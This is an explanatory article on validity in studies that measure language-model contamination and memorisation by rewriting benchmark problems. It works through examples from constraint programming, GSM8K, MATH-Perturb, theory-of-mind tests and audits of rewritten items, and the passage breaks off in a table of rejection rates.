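# Construct, internal and external validity in studies that test language models on modified benchmark problems

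## What a modified-benchmark study claims and how it can be wrong

In a modified-benchmark study, researchers rewrite problems from a published test and compare how well a language model answers the original and rewritten versions. If the score falls, they often conclude that the model had recalled some of its answers to the originals from its training text instead of working them out. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how they rewrote the problems, what they know about the training text, how many problems they used and how widely they want to apply the result.

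### Benchmarks, contamination and the reasoning behind a rewrite

A modified-benchmark study starts from a published test, called a benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon of interest. In the widely used benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Each problem is called an item, and accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right.

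That figure means much less if the model was trained on the benchmark items. Contamination is the presence of those items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways it can happen. Developers may unintentionally scrape benchmark files from the web, or blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that reword a problem but keep its structure. They may also add benchmark items on purpose to raise a model's leaderboard rank. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies, items with the same meaning, and items from the same source, such as another random portion of the same benchmark. The term "contamination" fits the first two cases best, because in the third the model was trained on items similar to those in the test, not on the test items themselves.

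SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from public code projects, is a recent example of contamination. For a time, most leading developers reported their scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which one model spent up to 15 turns trying to get benchmark material from three others, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or word-for-word details of the problem statement. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

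Contamination is a property of the training data, whereas memorisation is about how the model answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation narrowly, as near-exact retrieval of a text sequence the model has seen before. A broader definition suits modified-benchmark studies better, in which a model memorises when it answers by recalling trained material on a problem meant to test whether it can work the answer out. A model can recall the right method, or just the final number, without being able to recite the problem. It may also have trained on an item without gaining anything from it.

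Since developers seldom publish their training data, researchers look for signs of memorisation in the models' answers. *RIDE* (2025) describes the common practice of pairing each original item (the problem as published) with a modified item (a rewritten version meant to test the same capability) and comparing the scores. The drop is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the modified items. The argument is that a rewrite disturbs recall, because the text no longer matches what the model trained on, but leaves the problem unchanged. If so, a model that works out its answers should do about as well on both versions, while a model that recalls them should do worse on the rewrite.

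*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) provides evidence that recall can behave this way. Nine models answered well-known riddles and altered versions to which the familiar answer no longer applied. Models that could complete more of the riddles nearly word for word tended to be more accurate on the genuine ones (a rank correlation of 0.88). Each standard deviation of better recall of a given riddle was associated with 1.43 times the odds of a right answer on the genuine version and 0.76 times the odds on the altered one. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy alone, because it ties success and failure to a separate measure of what each model remembered. Most studies have only the drop, so they need support for the claims that the rewrite disturbed recall and that it left everything else unchanged.

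### A small study of constraint programming

Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, applied this reasoning to constraint programming. Constraint programming is a way of solving combinatorial problems, such as timetables or packing puzzles, by stating the unknowns, the values each may take and the rules a solution must obey. A general-purpose program called a solver then searches for values that satisfy all the rules. *CP-SynC* (2026) calls these two stages modelling and solving. People would like language models to do the modelling, by turning a problem described in ordinary English into a formal statement that a solver can run. Specialists also call that formal statement a "model", so the term "constraint model" helps avoid confusion with the language model.

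Several earlier studies had found that language models write good constraint models for classic problems. Pellegrino and Mauro suspected that much of this success came from contamination, since the problems and their solutions are widely available online. They took the first ten problems in CSPLib, a public library of constraint problems, and added Sudoku as an illustration. They rewrote each problem twice. The first rewrite changed only the context. For example, a problem about car production became one about knapsacks. The second changed the context and added a distractor, text meant to leave the correct answer unchanged.

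The language models GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each received all three versions. They had one attempt per description, without worked examples, to write a constraint model in MiniZinc, an open-source language for such models. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a language model's output, to 0 and judged the results by hand. A constraint model counted as "correct" if it clearly attempted the intended problem, even if it expressed some of the rules wrongly. A stricter measure, "run", also required it to execute without major repairs.

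Correct constraint models, out of 11 problems:

| Version of the description | Claude 4 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| New context | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| New context and distractor | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Together, the three language models went from 30 correct answers out of 33 to 22 with a new context, and to 10 with both the new context and the distractor. Pellegrino and Mauro read this as "revealing shallow understanding and sensitivity to wording", and as a sign that the models rely on memorised formulations. Newer systems have since replaced all three models. GPT-5 was already available at the time, but the researchers left it out because it did not allow a temperature of 0. The scores are therefore mostly of historical interest as a measure of what language models can do, but the design is still typical and small enough to examine piece by piece.

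### Four kinds of validity

Pellegrino and Mauro discuss the weak points of their study under the headings of construct, internal and external validity. The terms come from psychology and education research. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, define validity as the approximate truth of an inference. Because validity is a property of the inference rather than the experiment, one experiment can support a modest conclusion well and an ambitious one badly. The book's opening example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The tapping was real, but Hans was responding to subtle cues from the people around him, so the inference that he could do arithmetic was wrong.

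**Construct validity** concerns whether a test measures what the researcher claims it measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as an attribute that psychologists assume people have and that shows in their test performance, such as proneness to anxiety. The question arises whenever no simple procedure can define the attribute being tested. Suppose students who score higher on a test also tend to get sweaty palms when told they have failed an exam. The test may measure anxiety or academic ambition, and only further evidence can show which. "Mathematical reasoning" is also a construct. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, contrast it with a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook. A claim needs more evidence the further it moves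 from the criterion towards the construct.

A modified-benchmark study has construct validity if its items and scores measure the capability named in its claim. Pellegrino and Mauro admit that their two measures simplify the notion of a good constraint model, and that they cannot guarantee that every rewrite is semantically equivalent to its original or equally difficult. A rewrite is semantically equivalent if it poses the same problem, so that every correct solution to one version, translated, is a correct solution to the other. Some of the fall in scores might therefore reflect ambiguous language rather than weak reasoning.

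**Internal validity** is whether the treatment made a difference in a specific experiment. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), called it the "basic minimum" for interpreting any experiment. In a modified-benchmark study the treatment is the rewrite, and researchers can often show well enough that rewriting lowered the score. But they usually claim a more particular cause, the loss of recall, and a rewrite changes several things at once. The study therefore has internal validity only if the stated cause, and not another, produced the difference. Pellegrino and Mauro had no access to the training data and could estimate contamination only indirectly, by having each language model complete a half-finished problem description, so they say they cannot settle whether the models memorised or reasoned. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study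 of models that write code, gives much the same caveat.

Unequal difficulty is a problem for both construct and internal validity. If a rewritten problem is harder than the original, it no longer measures quite the same thing, and the extra difficulty is also a rival explanation for the fall in scores. The two headings are useful for finding problems, and it matters less which one a problem is listed under.

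**External validity** is the extent to which a result holds beyond the study that produced it. Campbell and Stanley asked to which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalises. For language models, the question is whether a result extends to other problems, models, languages and conditions of use. Pellegrino and Mauro note that ten library problems and a Sudoku do not represent all of constraint programming, that a different modelling language or type of language model might give different results, and that they used only English descriptions.

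Their list omits **statistical conclusion validity**, which concerns whether the data support the claim that a difference exists. In practice, according to Shadish and colleagues, this means asking how large and how reliable the association between treatment and outcome is. The question matters with only 11 problems, because one more right or wrong answer changes a model's accuracy by nine percentage points. The omission is common. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

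A critic can always add another possible threat to validity. Shadish and colleagues suggest three questions for narrowing the list. How would the threat apply in this case? Is there evidence that it is plausible, and not merely possible? Would it push results in the same direction as the observed effect? The third question is especially useful in modified-benchmark studies, because some faults in a rewrite raise scores and so cannot explain why they fell.

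### What a drop consists of

It helps to write the rival explanations as parts of a sum:

*observed drop = lost benefit of recall + added difficulty + changed or ambiguous problems + side demands + chance and selection*

Most studies are meant to investigate the first term, but they measure the total. Any term can be zero or negative.

**Lost benefit of recall.** Imagine a twin of the tested model, identical except that it never trained on the benchmark. Call the tested model's advantage over its twin *b* on the original items and *b′* on the modified ones. Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives

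*drop = (b − b′) + (the twin's own drop)*

The term in brackets is the benefit of recall that is lost in the rewrite, and the twin's drop contains everything else. The study therefore detects only the part of the benefit that the rewrite removes. If recall helps equally on both versions, *b* − *b′* is zero no matter how contaminated the model is.

Exposure to a benchmark problem in training can still raise a model's accuracy after the problem is modified. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested this with 2,048 new database and Python tasks. Each had four possible answers, and the right one depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh gave extra training to paired copies of two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, so that for every task one copy had seen the private fact and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on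 the model and the type of task. It still helped after a paraphrase (3.2 to 10.3 points) and after a rewrite that kept the structure but changed the database layout or programming interface (2.8 to 5.6 points).

For Gemma on database tasks, the structural rewrite cut the benefit from 10.7 points to 5.6, so a drop in score would have reflected about half of it. For Mistral on the same tasks, the benefit was 3.2 points before the rewrite and 3.3 after, so a drop would have reflected none of it. Singh's tasks may exaggerate the problem, since every version depended on the same private fact, but a small drop still does not rule out contamination. A drop can also overstate the benefit. If a modification changes the right answer, as in the altered riddles, recall lowers the score, *b′* falls below zero, and the lost benefit is larger than the original benefit.

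**Added difficulty.** A rewrite may pose the same problem but be harder to solve because it is longer, less conventionally worded or less explicit about a step. One symptom is that several models fail on the same rewrite. *CleanScore* (2026), which describes a method for auditing benchmarks from the outside, checks for this by counting the items that at least two models answered correctly in the original but got wrong in both rewrites. On ARC, a set of school science questions, there were three such items, compared with 0.7 expected by chance. One of the three had a rewrite that was ungrammatical whichever answer the model chose. Shared failures are a reason to reread an item, but they do not establish the cause, because models that had all memorised the same famous problem would also fail together on its rewrites.

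**Changed or ambiguous problems.** If the rewrite poses a different problem or allows a second reading, a model can lose the mark for an answer that may be sensible. This term is negative when the rewrite repairs a fault in the original. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which generates variants of school mathematics problems, includes a wage problem that originally did not say whether a month means four weeks or 30 days. The variant specified four weeks, and models scored higher on some items of this kind after rewriting. Faults in the originals can also be more widespread. When OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, it found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

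**Side demands.** An item often requires something besides the capability under test, such as counting, long arithmetic or a strict answer format. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of benchmarks require structured output such as JSON, a data format that can itself cause errors. A side demand that lowers scores equally on the original and modified versions doesn't affect the drop between them. It adds to the drop when the modification makes it harder to meet, for instance by replacing small numbers with large ones in a problem meant to test reasoning.

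**Chance and selection.** A model may answer the same item differently on another run, and any set of items is a small sample of those that the researchers might have used. Selecting items by their earlier results can turn this random variation into a bias. *Reveree* (2026) reports tests of language models on reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does. The researchers renamed and paraphrased challenges from hacking competitions, but rescored each model only on challenges that it had already solved. Each model therefore started at 100%, and chance could only lower its score. Campbell and Stanley described the reverse case as statistical regression, in which pupils picked for their poor test results will on average do better next time, even if nobody teaches them anything. A bias towards lower scores can't explain the small changes on picoCTF, one of the two benchmarks,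 where no model's solve rate moved by more than five points. The rates fell further on the other benchmark, NYU-CTF, and the selection effect is a possible explanation for that drop.

The sum is an accounting method, and it does not mean that every failure has one cause. A model might cope with a harder wording if it remembers the answer, and fail only when the wording is harder and it does not. Whether to attribute that failure to recall or to difficulty is then partly a matter of convention.

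The total drop in accuracy is not enough to work out its parts. Suppose two studies, A and B, each test one model on 200 original items and 200 modified ones. Each model answers 160 original items (80%) and 140 modified items (70%) correctly.

| Part of the drop, in percentage points | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Lost benefit of recall | 8 | 0 |
| Added difficulty | 3 | 4 |
| Changed or ambiguous problems | −2 | 3 |
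| Side demands | 0 | 2 |
| Chance and selection | 1 | 1 |
| **Observed drop** | **10** | **10** |

In study A, recall supplied at least 8 of the model's 80 points, and the model would probably score 72% or less on new problems of the same kind. In study B, the rewriting exposed no recall; the researchers wrote a harder and partly faulty test. Someone who saw only the two accuracies could not tell these situations apart. It would help greatly to also test a reference model, which is one that researchers know or presume was not trained on the benchmark. If a reference model of similar ability took both tests, its accuracy should fall, chance aside, by about 1 point in study A (3 − 2) and by about 9 in study B (4 + 3 + 2).

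## Stating the claim and choosing a modification that can test it

How much each cause contributes to a drop in accuracy depends largely on what the researchers changed. Changing the numbers makes a remembered answer useless, but it can also make the arithmetic harder. Changing only the cover story keeps the arithmetic the same, so a remembered answer may still be right. No single modification suits every purpose, so researchers should decide what they want to claim before they change any items.

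### Writing the claim first

A testable claim specifies a capability, the conditions under which the model should show it, and a result that would count against the claim. "Model M can reason mathematically" specifies only the capability. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest three questions to determine how much evidence such a claim needs. Is the claim about a construct or a criterion? Did the researchers measure what the claim is about? If not, does the measurement support the claim directly, or only through another construct?

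Suppose the evidence is M's accuracy on GSM8K. Mathematical reasoning is a construct distinct from accuracy on school word problems, so the researchers must show that the score reflects reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues list three kinds of evidence for this. Structural evidence shows that the test captures the component skills of reasoning, convergent evidence shows that the score agrees with other measures of reasoning, and discriminant evidence shows that the score does not simply follow something else, such as memorisation. A modified-benchmark study supplies mainly discriminant evidence, so a model whose accuracy did not fall on the modified problems could still be very poor at geometry or proofs.

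A narrower claim needs less support. An example is "Given a school word problem in English with whole numbers below 1,000, and room to write out its steps but no calculator, M is as accurate with new numbers as with the published ones." This claim is about a criterion, so the researchers need not settle what reasoning is. They still need a fair sample of problems, and evidence from other settings if they want to apply the result there. In an example from Salaudeen and colleagues, high accuracy on olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

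The researchers should then say what would count against the claim. For M, they might decide in advance on a drop of more than three points, beyond what chance and harder arithmetic can explain. If the claim is instead that part of M's GSM8K score comes from recall, a drop no larger than the reference model's would count against it, but only weakly, because Singh's experiment showed that the benefit of exposure can persist after problems are rewritten.

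Pellegrino and Mauro suspected contamination, and concluded that their models showed shallow understanding and sensitivity to wording. Contamination is a fact about the training data, sensitivity to wording is a pattern in the answers, and understanding is a construct. A plain paraphrase of the car-production problem would have tested sensitivity to wording most directly. Turning it into a knapsack problem changes the wording, the setting and the resemblance to other well-known problems at once, so a wrong answer is only weak evidence for each of the three claims.

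### Kinds of modification

The table shows eight ways to modify one item: "Maya has 3 boxes of 8 pencils. She gives 6 pencils to her brother. How many does she have left?" The answer is 18.

| Modification | Example | What should stay fixed | What a drop could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Maya becomes Tomasz | Everything else, including the answer | Reliance on the exact text |
| New numbers | 5 boxes of 7 pencils, 9 given away (answer 26) | The steps of the solution | Recall of the old answer, or weak arithmetic |
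| Paraphrase | "Maya had 3 boxes of 8 pencils before giving her brother 6. How many remain?" | Every fact, and the answer | Reliance on familiar wording, or a less clear text |
| New context | "A theatre has 3 rows of 8 seats, and 6 seats are broken. How many can people use?" | The quantities, their relations and the answer | Reliance on a familiar setting, or ignorance of the new one |
| Distractor | "Her brother is 11 years old." | All the relevant facts, and the answer | Trouble ignoring irrelevant text |
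| Changed rule | All numbers, including the answer, are in base 9 (answer 20) | The story and the steps | Dependence on the usual rule, or lack of practice with the new one |
| Changed premise | Her brother gives *her* 6 pencils (answer 30) | Nearly all the wording | Answering the familiar problem instead of the new one |
| Freshly written item | "A ferry makes 4 trips with 12 passengers each. 5 passengers travel free. How many pay?" (answer 43) | The topic, the number of steps and the difficulty | An advantage on published items, or harder new ones |

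An important difference between modifications is whether they change the answer. New names, a paraphrase, a new context or a distractor leave it the same, so a model that recognises the problem can answer correctly by recalling the original answer. New numbers and changed premises usually make the recalled answer wrong. Researchers can then count how many wrong answers match the original one, which is more direct evidence of recall than a drop in accuracy.

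Newly written items avoid published text, but they cannot be compared one-to-one with originals, and their difficulty is hard to control. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, wrote new items to match the logic of a published test on understanding hints. People and one of the language models scored higher on the new items. Familiarity with the published items would have raised scores on those instead, so the new items were probably easier.

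It is also best to make one change at a time. Pellegrino and Mauro added their distractor only to descriptions that already had a new context, so their results don't show whether it would have lowered performance as much in the original context or did so mainly because the new setting was unfamiliar.

### Why "should not matter" is an assumption

The table's third column contains a judgement about what the capability includes. Suppose a model fails when each of Maya's boxes holds 8,417 pencils. If mathematical reasoning means only choosing the right operations, the failure may not be one of reasoning. If it also includes carrying them out, bigger numbers make the task harder, and even a model that reasons well should lose some marks. Either way, the failure isn't evidence of recall until the researchers have accounted for the harder arithmetic.

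Harmless-looking changes to a question can affect people's answers too. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) describe how models can answer logically equivalent questions differently when the phrasing changes, and relate this to well-known biases in human judgement. People would therefore also fail a test of reasoning that required equal accuracy under every such change.

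*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) sorts benchmark problems into three levels, modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". Level 1, "observe", consists of the original problems. Level 2, "mutate", changes values or adds irrelevant information but keeps the core logic. Level 3, "imagine", adds a statement that revises something earlier in the problem. The paper openly states the assumption that a true reasoning model should do equally well on levels 1 and 2.

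To modify GSM8K, they started from a short Python program that solved each problem, changed the program and ran it to get the new answer. For most types of change, GPT-4o then described it in words. As a check, GPT-4o translated the new problem back into code, which had to produce the same answer. A manual review found that up to 6.7% of the new items were invalid, depending on the type of change.

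Applied to Maya's pencils, the five main changes would look like this:

- *SampleValues* (level 2) replaces the numbers in the text.
- *UselessInfo* (level 2) adds a quantity that does not affect the answer.
- *CounterFactual* (level 3) leaves the text alone and adds "Suppose instead that each box holds 5 pencils."
- *AddDependence* (level 3) adds a new quantity that alters an old one, such as "Assume that 2 pencils are missing from each box."
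- *InsertConditional* (level 3) adds a rule such as "If Maya has more than 20 pencils, she gives none away."

Most models got about 95% of the original items right. Nearly all scored around 10 points lower when only the values changed. Irrelevant information reduced accuracy less, especially for larger models. Accuracy was much lower on level 3. Xu and colleagues infer from the level 2 results that the models rely to some degree on recall of their training data, and from the level 3 results that the models struggle to work new logic into a problem.

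Since most of the changes add a step, the study also compared items with equal numbers of steps. The modified items were still harder, and level 3 items with three steps were harder than originals with seven. This is good evidence that the extra steps alone don't explain the difficulty. But step counts don't capture the size of the numbers or the need to revise a sentence already read. *SampleValues* and *CounterFactual* can make the same change to the same number, so comparing them on matched values would show how much of the difficulty comes from the revision.

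Another of their results weakens the case that a drop in score on modified problems means a model lacks an ability. In the main experiment, each prompt contained eight worked examples from the ordinary GSM8K training set. When the researchers supplied both original and modified examples, most models did significantly better on the modified items. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model to reason, so some of the models could probably already solve these items but had trouble with the unfamiliar form of the task.

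### Keeping or breaking the solution method

A model may solve a problem with new numbers because it has learned a standard method for that type of problem, even if it cannot tell when the method applies. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem. The original method still solves the simple version, but the hard version contains a small edit that makes that method fail.

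In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The solver must find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the solver must find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but the second presenter must also be in the middle. This is true of a third of the consecutive seatings, so the answer is 1/36.

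Both versions had to stay as close as possible to the original text but have a different answer. A second annotator checked each answer, and the researchers re-examined every problem on which the model o1-mini gave a different answer from the key. Removing faulty items left 279 pairs. The researchers tested 18 models without tools, because a brute-force search program can easily solve many of the problems. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the pattern in the scores still matters but how high they are does not.

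| Accuracy (%) | Original | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions, and o1-mini scored 15.8 points lower on them than on the original items. (The 16.5 in the paper's abstract is the drop from the simple versions.) The annotators wrote the hard versions to need more advanced skills, so the drop does not show memorisation. The simple versions serve as a control. Since o1-mini did not lose accuracy on them, new numbers and edited text alone do not explain its drop on the hard versions. The remaining explanations are that the mathematics was harder or that the model applied the old method where it no longer worked.

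To look for the misapplied method, Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors per model by hand. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. Claude, for example, sometimes reduced the new seating question to the old one and answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts it was right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind. The examples are suggestive, but someone who had never seen the original could also overlook the order of the presenters. For all but three models, under 10% of the errors on the hard versions matched the original answer, so simple recitation was rare.

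The researchers got firmer evidence by putting the original problem and its solution into the prompt. Among the large commercial models, this corrected 24% to 40% of the previous errors on the hard versions. It also made many right answers wrong, and for most models the net gain was less than five points. Because the researchers had supplied the original, they knew the model had seen it and could observe that it misled the model.

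The researchers wrote simple versions of problems from both the training and test portions of MATH. MetaMath 13B solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% of their simple versions. On the test problems, its accuracy rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. If the edits had merely made the problems harder, accuracy should have fallen in both portions. A large drop only on problems that developers were free to train on strongly suggests recall.

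### What failure and success can show

A model that has a capability can be expected to succeed on a test item only if it also understands the wording, the item has one right answer, and nothing else in the task is too difficult. The model may therefore fail because one of these conditions isn't met, even though it has the capability. It may also succeed without the capability, by finding the answer in some other way. Both problems came up in a dispute over whether language models have theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel.

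Psychologists often test theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. In one, a bag full of popcorn has a label reading "chocolate". Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label. Someone with theory of mind will say that Sam expects chocolate. Early in 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that the best models of the time answered questions about such stories about as well as nine-year-old children.

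Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered the stories and gave them to GPT-3.5. When the bag was transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it was full of chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, and 97% when a friend had told her to ignore the label and she believed the friend. It was 87% even when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. Ullman also altered a story in which Mark moves a cat while John is out. When asked where Mark himself thought the cat was, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the place Mark had moved it from.

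Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average score. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table instead of learning to multiply. This example is less decisive than it looks, because many people who know how to multiply cannot do 213 × 261 in their heads. Psychologists distinguish **competence**, the underlying ability, from **performance**, what someone does on a given occasion. Limited working memory can make a competent person perform badly.

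It turned out that the alterations were not trivial for people. Strachan and colleagues gave them to 757 participants, who also failed on half of them. People still did significantly better than the models, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out, so this does not excuse the models. It does change how much a failure tells us. By the rules of probability,

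*odds against the capability after a failure = odds before × P(failure if absent) ÷ P(failure if present)*

Suppose a model without theory of mind would fail an altered story 80% of the time. If a model with theory of mind would fail 5% of the time, one failure multiplies the odds that the tested model lacks theory of mind by 16. If a model with theory of mind would fail half the time, the factor is 1.6. Human failure rates are an imperfect guide to these probabilities for a machine, but using them is better than assuming that a competent reasoner never fails.

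In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) modified the transparent-bag story in small steps to find the cause of the failures. They found that models often missed the ordinary inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Whether this is a failure of theory of mind depends on the definition. Ullman counts knowing what others can see among the basic principles of theory of mind. A narrower definition covers only reasoning from what someone has seen to what they believe, which makes the missing inference a separate skill that the task also requires. The disagreement is partly about how to define the capability, which more test results cannot settle.

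A model can fail a test despite having the ability being tested. In one story from a test of social blunders, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible, and the question is whether she knew they were new. Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse than people on this test, nearly always because it answered that the story did not give enough information. When they asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 was right every time, so it could draw the inference but had been reluctant to commit to it.

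The weaker model LLaMA2-70B had beaten the human participants on the same test. But the correct answer was always that the speaker did not know, so a model could get full marks by giving that answer every time. The researchers wrote new versions in which the speaker's remark implied neither knowledge nor ignorance, or implied that the speaker did know. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish between these two versions, which suggests that its high score came largely from a bias towards answering that the speaker did not know.

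Success is also harder to interpret once a test is well known. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which developers train a model on the examples it failed until it passes them, without changing how it works out its answers. They compare this to adding each missed problem to a multiplication table. They also think much of the dispute arises because "having" theory of mind can mean either giving the answers people give or reaching them by the same kind of computation. Right answers show that a model has theory of mind in the first sense for the items tested, but are only indirect evidence for the second.

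Newer models do much better than GPT-3.5 did. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, in case recent models had trained on his. When Claude reasoned step by step before answering, it got full marks on five of the seven stories. Without that reasoning, it got 70% of the marks on the same five. Its failures without reasoning therefore did not show that it lacked the ability.

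GPT-5, Claude and the other models failed the remaining two stories, except that GPT-5 got half marks on one. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models cannot easily picture the scene. The stories may also be at fault. In one, someone moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is away, and the expected answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase when he returns. Ullman's version says that the character looks around the room first. The new version leaves this out and says only that Adu does not know what happened, so one could reasonably answer that he will look where he left the flower. De Haan and colleagues did not test the stories on people, which would have helped show whether the stories were at fault.

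*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which models and people had to bring about beliefs in others by planning and acting. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, people about 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 34%. Even these models are no longer the latest, and the gap between them is large, so it makes little sense to ask whether "language models" in general have theory of mind. Adults have theory of mind and still failed almost half the time, so a model's failures on these tasks don't by themselves show that it lacks theory of mind.

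The wording of the claim therefore determines what a failure refutes. If the claim is that a model will answer correctly under stated conditions, a reliable failure under those conditions refutes it, whatever the cause. Hu and colleagues accept this strict standard for models in settings where mistakes could cause emotional or physical harm. If the claim is about competence, they recommend listing the other demands of the task, adding control items that test whether the model can meet them, and measuring human performance. Some models usually succeed but fail after small changes to a problem. Song and colleagues classify this as a lack of robustness, separate from outright inability, and a lack of robustness is often the most accurate description of a modified benchmark's findings.

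## Checking that a rewritten item still poses the same problem

A drop in accuracy shows a lack of robustness only if the modified items still pose the original problems. Rewriters often change a problem without noticing, because they know what the original meant and read that meaning into the new wording.

### How equivalence fails

Let *S* be the set of correct solutions to the original, and *S′* the set of correct solutions to the rewrite, translated back into the original's terms. The two items are semantically equivalent if *S* = *S′*. Adding a requirement can make *S′* smaller than *S*, and omitting a constraint can make it larger. If researchers change the answer on purpose, they need to check instead that the new problem has one correct answer and that the answer key contains it.

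Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, set four conditions for a legitimate rewrite. The rewrite must preserve the facts and assumptions, the constraints and goal, and the set of correct answers and their format. The rewriter must also work without seeing the answer, so that it doesn't leak into the text. The rewrite may suggest a different way to solve the problem.

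The pencil problem from the previous section (3 boxes of 8 pencils, 6 given away, 18 left) can go wrong in several ways:

| Fault | Rewritten text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added requirement | "She gives 6 pencils to her brother and as many to her sister." | The answer is now 12 |
| Lost constraint | "She gives some pencils to her brother." | Many answers fit |
| Second reading | "Six of the pencils are for her brother." | 18 if she has handed them over, 24 if she has not |
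| No solution | "She gives 30 pencils to her brother." | She has only 24 |
| Wrong answer key | 5 boxes of 7 pencils, 9 given away, key still 18 | The right answer is 26 |

Even a one-word change can create several defensible answers. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 90% to 9% when "the lady will" became "the lady will not". The answer key for the negated version accepts only the least plausible of the four endings, but the lady would presumably not do any of the three implausible things. Someone who understood the negation and picked one of those three at random would score 33%. The ambiguity is a flaw in the negated version, but it doesn't fully explain a score of 9%.

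### How invalid items create a false drop

Suppose a model answers 90% of 200 original items correctly and is just as good at the rewritten ones. If 20 of the rewrites (10%) have a wrong answer key, the model gets 162 of the 180 valid items right and no marks on the other 20. Its score is 162 out of 200, or 81%, so accuracy appears to drop by nine points although the model has lost nothing. In general,

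*false drop = r × (a − g)*

where *r* is the share of invalid items, *a* is the model's accuracy on valid items and *g* is its score on the invalid ones. If the 20 items were ambiguous instead, and the model chose the intended reading half the time, *g* would be 45% and the false drop 4.5 points. A model with an accuracy of 50% would lose only five points to the wrong keys, so invalid items can make a better model look more fragile.

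If the rate of invalid items among Xu and colleagues' changed-number problems was near their maximum of 6.7%, those items could account for up to six of the roughly 10 points that most models lost.

Other audits have found rates both above and below 10%. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked the output of three automatic methods for rewriting mathematics problems. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) asked three annotators to compare rewritten combinatorial problems with their originals. In *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ten experts reviewed altered data-analysis tasks. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is only a rough comparison because its language models wrote entirely new items.

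| Audit | Items | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Rewritten GSM8K problems | 5–13%, by method (incorrect answer) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Rewritten MATH problems | 13–20%, by method (incorrect answer) |
| Sayeedi and colleagues | Combinatorial problems that had passed automatic checks | 4.2% |
| Shi and colleagues | Data-analysis tasks that had passed automatic checks | About 14% |
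| Li and colleagues | HellaSwag variants before quality control | 54% |
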